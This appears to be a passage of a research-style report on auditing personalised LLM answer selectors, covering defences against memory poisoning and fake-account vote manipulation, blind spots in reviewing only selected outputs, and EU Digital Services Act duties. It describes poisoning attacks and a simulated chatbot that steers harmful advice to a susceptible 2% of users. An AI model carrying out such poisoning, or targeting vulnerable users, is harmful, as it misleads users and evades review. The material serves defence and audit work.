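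Retraining also helps only if the operator notices the attack and has clean data. A selector retrained every night on that day's votes will also learn from the fake ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns of a similar problem with routers, whose past decisions can become training data for later versions. Small size is therefore an advantage for an operator who checks every new version against a trusted set of test cases, but without those checks, frequent retraining gives attackers more opportunities.

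### Defences

One defence for profiles is to record where each entry came from and limit what entries from untrusted sources can do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that the system must attach this record when it first saves the entry. Otherwise an attacker can disguise the source, for instance by getting the assistant to summarise a malicious page and save the summary as its own. Existing defences, which judge an entry by its content or history, let these attacks succeed up to 68% of the time. The proposed method stopped all of them in tests on eight models, without blocking legitimate uses.

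The links that Microsoft found would test this defence, because a request filled in by a link can look like something the user typed. The system has to record that the link supplied it. Tracking sources is also harder when the profile is a list of numbers, since one planted entry may affect many of them. The operator would need to keep the original records and recompute the profile without the suspect ones.

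Judging entries by how trustworthy they look is less promising. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that a strict threshold can block every entry, while a loose one lets subtle attacks through. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise, but this helps only the users who check.

An operator can limit how much one account's feedback affects other people's answers. If each account could contribute only one vote on encouraging answers, the attack on the 2% group would need about 250 accounts instead of one very active one. The limit need not weaken personalisation, because an account's votes can still count fully towards its own profile. It makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it. Mao and colleagues point out that websites often restrict registrations from one device and that running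 many accounts is expensive, yet 0.05% of a platform with a million users is only 500 accounts.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, but the limit loosens when an attacker controls many accounts. With ε = 0.1 per account, one fake account can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most 1.11. With 50 accounts working together, the limit rises to e⁵, or about 148, which gives almost no protection.

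Combining several scorers makes it harder for a manipulated candidate to win, provided the scorers have different weaknesses. Nimase and colleagues tried two filters: a language model that judged whether a description was written to influence the ranking, and a list of promotional words. The table shows how far edited items still rose in the ranking on average, as a share of the distance from last place to first.

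| Edit | No filter | Language model judge | Word list | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewrite | 12.5% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Added statistics | 9.0% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Repeated trials, with a stronger model writing the edits | 17.7% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 8.1% |

Together the filters removed at least three-quarters of the gain from the first two edits but only about half of the gain from the third. They also flagged about 10% of unedited descriptions. In a shop, these false alarms harm honest sellers, and *SCI-Defense* (2026) recommends that platforms explain each demotion so that sellers can appeal. False alarms do less harm in a chatbot, because the selector can usually move on to the next candidate. The attackers in these tests did not know about the filters, so the results may overstate how well the filters work.

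Several scorers trained on the same votes would add little protection against fake accounts, since the same false votes would skew them all. At least one scorer should be trained on data that outsiders' votes cannot change, such as ratings by paid reviewers.

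## What reviewers can miss when they see only the selected output

Testing every new version of a selector protects users only against the problems that the tests bring out. Most tests look at what the system shows. A reviewer, who may work for the operator, an audit firm or a regulator, types a request, reads the answer and decides whether it is acceptable. With a selector, that leaves out the rejected candidates and the answers that other users would have received. Harm can escape the reviewer in three ways:

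| What happens | What the reviewer sees | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system discards harmful candidates without recording them | Only acceptable answers | A log of every candidate |
| The selector shows harmful answers only to certain users | A low average rate | Separate rates for different groups of users |
| Testers all use one default profile | Answers for a user who may be unlike any real one | Tests with many profiles |

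All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers delete unused candidates to save space, and testers start from an empty profile so that colleagues can repeat their results. A selector can learn to treat users differently from their ratings alone, as happened with the simulated chatbot that gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who were susceptible.

A discarded candidate harms nobody at the time, but it is evidence of what the generator produces. The system could show the same text to a user with a different profile, or to any user once the selector is updated.

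### How many trials it takes

Suppose again that the share-trading chatbot's selector favours encouragement for a susceptible 2% of users and caution for everyone else. The susceptible users see encouragement 66% of the time and the others almost never, so the overall rate is only 1.3% (0.02 × 0.656). A reviewer who compares this with the generator's rate of 12.5% will conclude that the selector removes nine-tenths of the encouragement.

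To work out how many trials would uncover this, let q be the share of users affected and r the share of their answers that show the problem. A trial with a randomly drawn user finds a case with probability qr and misses with probability 1 − qr. If the trials are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − qr)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that probability must fall to 0.05:

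`(1 − qr)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qr)`

If 2% of users have an affected profile (q = 0.02) and a trial with such a profile reveals the problem 65.6% of the time (r = 0.656), a reviewer needs 227 randomly drawn test users for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A reviewer who already has an affected profile can use it in every trial (q = 1) and needs only three. A reviewer who uses a default profile outside the 2% would probably find nothing, even in a million trials.

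| Users affected | Encouraging answers among those they get | Trials with random profiles | Trials with an affected profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 22 | 3 |
| 2% | 66% | 227 | 3 |
| 0.2% | 66% | 2,281 | 3 |
| 2% | 10% | 1,497 | 29 |

These numbers hold only if every trial uses a question about trading and the reviewer recognises the problem each time. If the reviewer overlooks one encouraging answer in five, perhaps because every statement in it is true, 284 trials are needed instead of 227. Using more questions per test user is an inefficient way to make up the difference. With three questions each, the reviewer needs 155 users but 465 requests, most of them for users outside the affected group.

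A reviewer can easily dismiss a single case among 227 answers as a random error. To check, the reviewer can repeat the request three times with the same profile. The chance of seeing the problem again would be about 4% if it affected all users equally, at a rate of 1.3%, and 96% if the profile caused it.

Finding no harmful answers in a test is only weak evidence that small groups of users don't receive them. After 300 trials without a harmful answer, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% could still mean that almost 1% of users get the harmful answer every time.

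### A faulty generator behind a careful selector

A selector that works well can hide a fault in the generator. Suppose an update raises the generator's share of encouraging answers from one in eight to one in two, while the selector always favours caution. Users then see encouragement only when all eight candidates contain it, which happens 0.4% of the time, and reviewers of the selected answers may notice nothing. The fault comes to light when something else changes:

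| Later change | Encouraging answers that users see |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The operator cuts the pool from eight candidates to two to save money | 25% |
| The selector breaks down and the system shows a random candidate | 50% |
| A new selector always favours encouragement | 99.6% |

An engineer investigating the sudden rise would naturally suspect the most recent change, although the generator may have been faulty for months. Testing the generator alone would have revealed that fault, but it would not reveal problems that the selector makes more common. An operator therefore needs to test both the generator and the complete system.

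Removing bad candidates is still a benefit to users. The operator just needs to keep counting them.

### Recording the whole pool

An operator can make both tests possible on real traffic by logging the whole pool for each request. The log would contain the request, every candidate with its score, the profile at the time, and the versions of the generator and the selector. Reviewers could then count all the harmful candidates, including those no one saw. They could also rescore the same pool under a different profile. Because the candidates stay the same, any change in the choice comes from the profile.

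Re-ranking a logged pool takes much less work than running new trials, especially when the selector is small. In the share-trading example, about two-thirds of pools contain at least one encouraging answer. If a reviewer re-ranks one of those pools under 149 randomly drawn profiles, there is a 95% chance that at least one profile belongs to someone in the affected 2%, for whom the selector will pick an encouraging answer. Re-ranking requires no new candidates, whereas the 227 ordinary trials would require 1,816. At the speed that Ma and colleagues measured for their small ranker, scoring eight candidates under 149 profiles would take about two milliseconds, if the log includes the hidden states the ranker needs.

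Re-ranking the logged pool misses part of the profile's effect if the profile is also in the generator's prompt, because the candidates were then written to suit the original user. If the prompt doubles the base rate of encouragement to 25% and the selector then raises it to 90%, re-ranking can measure the second increase but not the first. Measuring the first increase requires generating new pools with the profile removed or replaced. Re-ranking also covers only one reply at a time, so it misses how a different reply would have changed the user's later questions.

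### A profile-shuffle test

Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, carried out a test of this kind. The selectors had to match each user's tolerance for toxic language. Slanina took the users from PRISM, a public dataset in which a diverse group of people rated chatbot answers. For 1,326 of them, the thesis calculates a profile of six numbers, one for each kind of toxicity, such as insults or threats:

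`w = sum of (dislike × toxicity) / sum of dislike, over all answers the person rated`

Dislike runs from 0 for an answer with the top rating to 1 for an answer with the lowest. A high w is meant to show that the person is sensitive to that kind of toxicity. Slanina acknowledges that w depends mostly on how much toxic text a person happened to see and modestly on how they reacted to it.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight candidates for each of 200 prompts, and four selectors chose among them. Two selectors were large language models that read the candidates and the profile. The other two were formulas that compared each candidate's toxicity scores with a target derived from the profile. Slanina ran everything four times, for 800 choices per selector. The main measure was the average gap between the toxicity of the chosen answer and that of the answer the person had preferred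 in PRISM. All four selectors reduced this error by 23% to 28% compared with generating a single answer.

That improvement could have come from choosing milder text for everyone. Slanina therefore re-ranked the same pools 10,000 times with the profiles shuffled among users. The table shows the results for the simpler of the two formulas.

| Profile given to the selector | Average error | Boundary-violation rate |
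|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.01432 | 41.2% |
| Another user's, at random | 0.01440 | 44.5% |
| The average of all users | 0.01353 | 42.8% |

Judged by average error, a stranger's profile worked about as well as the user's own (p = 0.42, so chance could easily explain the difference). The boundary-violation rate is how often the chosen answer was more toxic than the one the user had preferred, counting only the kinds of toxicity to which that user is more sensitive than most. This rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with the user's own profile than with a random one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003).

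Slanina explains that the average error cancels out differences between users. It is also lower for mild text, because most people's preferred answers contained little toxicity, and the average profile gave the lowest error.

The evidence for the second measure is thin. Slanina seems to have turned to it after the average error showed nothing, which makes a chance result more likely than the p-value suggests. The result was weaker for the other formula (p = 0.07) and absent for the two language models. All four runs use the same 200 prompts, and the thesis uses only one generator and one dataset. Its general point about averages follows from the arithmetic of the share-trading example and does not depend on these results.

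The recorded pools also contained good answers that the selectors had rejected. For the question of how many stars are on the American flag, the candidates included 50, 51 and 13. One formula chose 51 and the other chose 13, because toxicity scores don't measure accuracy. Both language models chose 50. A reviewer who saw only "13" would have blamed the generator for the selector's error.

### Averages that hide one user

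Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found a similar problem when they tested reward models on eight simulated users. Following the majority's preferences gave the right answer 93% of the time for one user and 33% of the time for another. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices served the second user badly, and an average over all eight would largely hide this. Training a separate model for each user solved the problem.

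But fitting a separate model to each user can make the models worse in ways that a test with a default profile would miss. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that did well on general tests of safety and reasoning, then fitted it to individual users. Its scores on those tests fell by up to 20%. A reviewer who approved the original model would have approved a model that didn't choose any user's answers. The scores fell with two sets of artificial preferences but stayed about the same with real people's ratings of summaries, where tastes differed little.

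An operator can guard against both problems by testing the selector as each kind of user would experience it and publishing the highest rate of harm in any group alongside the average. But with 1,000 groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 groups would look suspicious by chance alone, so reviewers have to confirm any striking result on new pools of candidate outputs.

### Storage and privacy

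Text takes up little space. If an answer is two kilobytes long and a service handles 100 million requests a day, storing the answers that users see takes 0.2 terabytes a day. Storing pools of eight candidates takes 1.6 terabytes, and pools of 64 take 12.8. Keeping the hidden states for a ranker like the one Ma and colleagues built would add about seven kilobytes per candidate, more than three times the size of its text.

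Logging a random sample of one request in 100 would reduce storage to 16 gigabytes a day for pools of eight candidates. The log would still contain about 20,000 pools a day from a group that makes up 2% of traffic, which is ample for estimating a rate. But a group of a few dozen people could go unrecorded for days.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a useful log links a person's request to their profile and to everything the selector evaluated. The scores of all eight candidates reveal more about the profile than the final choice does. Some rejected candidates may also contain guesses about the user, such as that they are in debt, which the user never saw and cannot contest. Slanina argues that even the six-number toxicity profile would, in a real product, need the protection that the GDPR gives to sensitive data, and that users should be able to inspect and delete it.

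An operator can reduce the exposure of user data by deleting logs after a few weeks or by replacing each profile with a broad group, but both make some tests impossible. Without the original profile, nobody can check why the selector made a particular choice, and a month of records will not show a fault that builds up over a year. Reviewers could also run swap tests with invented profiles, so that they never handle a real one, but these may lack the combination of details, such as late-night messages and unpaid bills, that sets off the harmful choice.

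The company could also keep the logs private and let reviewers submit profiles and questions, giving them only rates in return. Reviewers would then have to trust the company to run the tests honestly, or have an auditor watch the tests.

### What outsiders can find out

People outside the company usually have no logs and must work from what the system shows. They can create automated accounts or ask real users to donate records of what they saw.

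| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | The researcher can change one trait and keep everything else the same | The accounts may not resemble any real user |
| Donated data | The answers went to real people | Volunteers may be untypical, and nobody knows what they would have seen with another profile |
| Internal logs | They can include rejected candidates, scores and profiles | The operator decides what to record |

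Automated accounts allow a fair comparison, as in the YouTube audit that gave four bots identical histories and then had them behave differently. They also let a researcher make rare combinations of traits common. Suppose the affected 2% are users who are in debt, write late at night and usually follow the chatbot's advice. If a researcher randomly gives each trait to half of the accounts, about one account in eight will have all three, and the number of trials needed falls from 227 to 35. But the researcher must think of the right traits beforehand, and building a convincing history for each account may take weeks of conversation.

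Donated data need no such guesswork, but they contain few examples of rare problems. Among 1,000 typical volunteers, about 20 would belong to the affected group. If one person in 20 asks about trading for a living, only one of those 20 volunteers is likely to have done so. People who are in debt or heavily dependent on a chatbot may also be less willing to share their conversations.

Researchers using either method cannot tell whether an answer is encouraging because the selector chose it or because the generator had the profile in its prompt. To find out, they need the logs, or at least a way to turn the selector off.

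### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to this kind of information. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess and reduce the risks of their services, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. Applied to a selector, each of these duties, like the largest platforms' duty to offer a version without profiling, would help with some of the blind spots and leave others:

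| Duty | What it could reveal about a selector | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main parameters | That the score depends on, say, spending habits or predicted replies | Which users get which answers |
| Offer a version without profiling | How answers change when the profile is removed | Harm that appears only with certain profiles, if reviewers test just this version |
| Undergo an independent audit | Results of tests on internal data | Anything that the operator did not log or the auditor did not test |
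| Give researchers access to data | Patterns across groups of users | Small groups, if the data are averages |

Until recently these duties hardly applied to chatbots, but on 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is uncertain whether the duties will also cover ordinary chat, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. It is also unclear whether a selector would count as a recommender system, since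 it chooses among newly written texts.

### Audits and enforcement so far

Companies assess their own risks, and auditors then examine how well they have complied, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Auditors sometimes object. FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for two years running, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But Scott and Jahangir stress that these documents do not establish whether a company keeps its users safe. Some figures are also hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform. A company with a selector could likewise report how many harmful answers it had found without giving readers a way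 to judge how many it had missed.

The European Commission first found a company in breach of the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommender systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest reported in *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

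Other cases deal with personalised selection more directly. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected this as "entirely meritless", according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

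A second preliminary finding against TikTok, on 6 November, most closely addresses harm that reaches only some users. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Someone who never watches such videos, or a tester with a new account, would see little wrong with the feed.

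Enforcement of the rules on transparency and on offering a version without profiling has mostly concerned online shops. The European Commission is investigating Shein over both. AliExpress, another Chinese shopping site, made binding promises in June 2025 to explain its recommendations and give researchers public data. An independent trustee reports on whether it keeps them, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*. AliExpress also agreed to let users turn personalisation off. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from AliExpress Binding Commitments Under EU’s Digital Services Act* calls this a good start but says the promises are too vague about how the recommender system works.

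### What researchers can request

The act gives researchers two kinds of access. Any qualifying researcher, including one at a non-profit organisation, can ask for data that are already public on the service. Such data would be of little use for studying a chatbot's selector, because the chatbot's answers are private. Researchers who pass official vetting can request internal data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this second route to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

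A vetted researcher could in principle ask for a selector's logged pools, but a right of access cannot recover candidates the operator has deleted. The researcher and the operator may also disagree about what the researcher is entitled to. The act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering anonymised totals in formats they choose. For the share-trading chatbot, such a total might show that 1.3% of answers encouraged users to trade. To find the 2% of users who get that advice two times in three, the researcher would need rates for separate groups of profiles, or permission to re-rank the pools.
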